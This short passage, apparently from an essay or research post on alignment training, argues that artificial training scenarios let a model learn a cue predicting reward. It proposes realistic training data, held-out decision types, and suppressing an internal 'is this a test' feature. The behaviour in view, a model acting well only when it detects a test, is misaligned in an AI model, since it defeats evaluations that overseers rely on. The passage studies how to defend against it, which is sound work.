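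More scenarios of the same artificial kind won't solve this, because the cue would still predict the reward. Developers would need to train on cases that look like ordinary work, built from real conversations and long, untidy tasks, and hold out whole types of decision for testing. They could also look for an internal feature that tracks whether the model represents a situation as a test, suppress it, and check whether the model still behaves well.
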